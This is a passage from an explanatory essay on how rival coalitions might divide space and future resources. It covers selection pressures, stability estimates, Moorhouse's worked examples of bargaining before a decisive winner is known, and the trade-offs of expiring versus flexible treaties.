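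Selection of this kind requires colonies that differ and free territory to expand into. Exact copying would remove most of the differences. A treaty that assigned every star in advance would remove the free territory, provided colonies respected it even when their coalition was too far away to punish them. If stars were easy to defend, slower colonies could also keep what they had settled. Selection therefore seems most dangerous if settlement begins before the coalitions have agreed on anything.

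Aliens are the only outsiders that no agreement on Earth can control, and they might be more powerful than all three coalitions together. The models that Finnveden and colleagues consider best suggest that people won't see another civilisation for billions of years, even on assumptions that make aliens fairly common. A division could last a very long time before then, and even longer if invaders couldn't take settled territory.

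### How confident the proponents are

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, and those about aligning AI and keeping its goals from drifting somewhat less certain. They are especially confident that people could build a society that stayed stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could stop changing. Leaving aliens aside, they think a trillion-year society is more likely than not to be possible, and they say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. They don't estimate how likely anyone is to build one. Their main claim assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up and arm the institution.

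MacAskill roughly estimates that this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, mostly through events other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the value of the future were the sum of three equally important coin tosses, seeing the result of one would remove a third of the variance.

This one-in-three estimate covers every event with very long-lasting effects, including a global dictatorship, not just a permanent division among coalitions. In fact, MacAskill expects one country or group of allies will probably become far more powerful than everyone else, because rapid progress in AI could turn a small lead into a decisive one.

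### Deals before anyone knows who will win

If MacAskill is right about that, the best time to agree on a division may be before the leader is known. Moorhouse compares such an agreement to insuring a house against lightning, which is possible only before the lightning strikes.

In one of his examples, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each country cares about the logarithm of what it gets, this gamble is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each of them 5,000. They would accept anything above 100 each, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 to bargain over. The surplus shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer:

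| Favourite's chance of winning | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

Both sides would accept an even split as long as the favourite's chance of winning was below about 92%. If that chance were 99%, the favourite would demand at least 91% of everything. Moorhouse shows that, on average, waiting always reduces the surplus. The favourite may still be tempted to hold out, but its rival can offer it a larger share of the surplus to sign early.

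The example depends heavily on both countries being cautious. If both had linear values, each would value the gamble at slightly more than 5,000 units, so they would need another reason to share, such as avoiding the damage of a war.

When only one side is cautious, the other can sell it insurance. In Moorhouse's example, Annie and Bob will each have either 100 units or 10, with equal probability, depending on how much there is for everyone. Annie's values are linear in units and Bob's are logarithmic. Bob promises her 30 units if there is plenty, and she promises him 8 if there isn't. Annie's average holdings rise from 55 to 66. Bob's fall from 55 to 44, but he now values his gamble as much as a guaranteed 35.5 units, up from 31.6.

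The danger is that people sign away things they don't yet understand. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Moorhouse suggests several safeguards:

- People would have to pass a test showing that they understood the deal.
- A later AI model, chosen in advance, could cancel a deal that had been unwise given what people knew when they made it.
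- Nobody could commit more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources.
- Limits on how owners could use the resources would prevent serious harm to others.

He thinks deals between great powers are the most promising kind and the hardest to achieve. The safeguards suit individuals better than great powers. If the United States and China could commit only 10% of their future resources, the winner would still take nearly all of the other 90%. A test of understanding would also need an examiner that both governments accepted.

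### Agreements that expire

Spain and Portugal divided the non-Christian world between them within 15 months of Columbus's return from his first voyage. They had no maps of the Americas, and people didn't agree that Columbus had found a new continent. *carving up the future* warns that governments could divide space just as hastily and with as little knowledge, perhaps in 15 days. It suggests that people first agree to rule out a few outcomes that nearly everyone opposes, such as immortal sadistic dictators.

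Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends agreements that lapse unless the parties renew them, for instance after 20 years or after AIs have done a certain amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project because the first agreements were temporary. *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, which examines a random sample of treaties, finds that governments set end dates more often when they face more uncertainty.

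But an end date can remove most of the intended benefit of an early deal. If the United States and China agree to an even split for 20 years, and by then one has a 99% chance of winning a contest, it can demand 91% in exchange for renewing. Both would expect this and might spend the 20 years racing for the stronger position. The smallest coalition has the most to lose, since it would probably be the weakest party at every renewal.

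The coalitions could instead make the shares permanent and leave other terms open. In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe explains why treaties signed before advanced AI may fail if people follow them literally. The signatories don't know which future will happen, they can't list every possibility, and even an outcome they predict may be unlike anything they have experienced. He recommends that they agree now to accept certain later decisions and set standards for those decisions. For example, a treaty might promise each coalition a fair part of any new energy source and name an arbitrator to decide what is fair.

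Existing law lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but O'Keefe notes that no state has succeeded with this argument in court. The rule also excludes treaties that establish boundaries. If a treaty dividing space counted as one, a coalition that had signed away a region without knowing it was valuable couldn't use the rule to leave.

Flexible terms avoid that problem but give a lot of power to whoever interprets them. If the arbitrator is an AI that the 60% coalition built, the other two coalitions might do better with a crude rule that gives them 30% and 10% of everything, even if the rule works badly in some cases.
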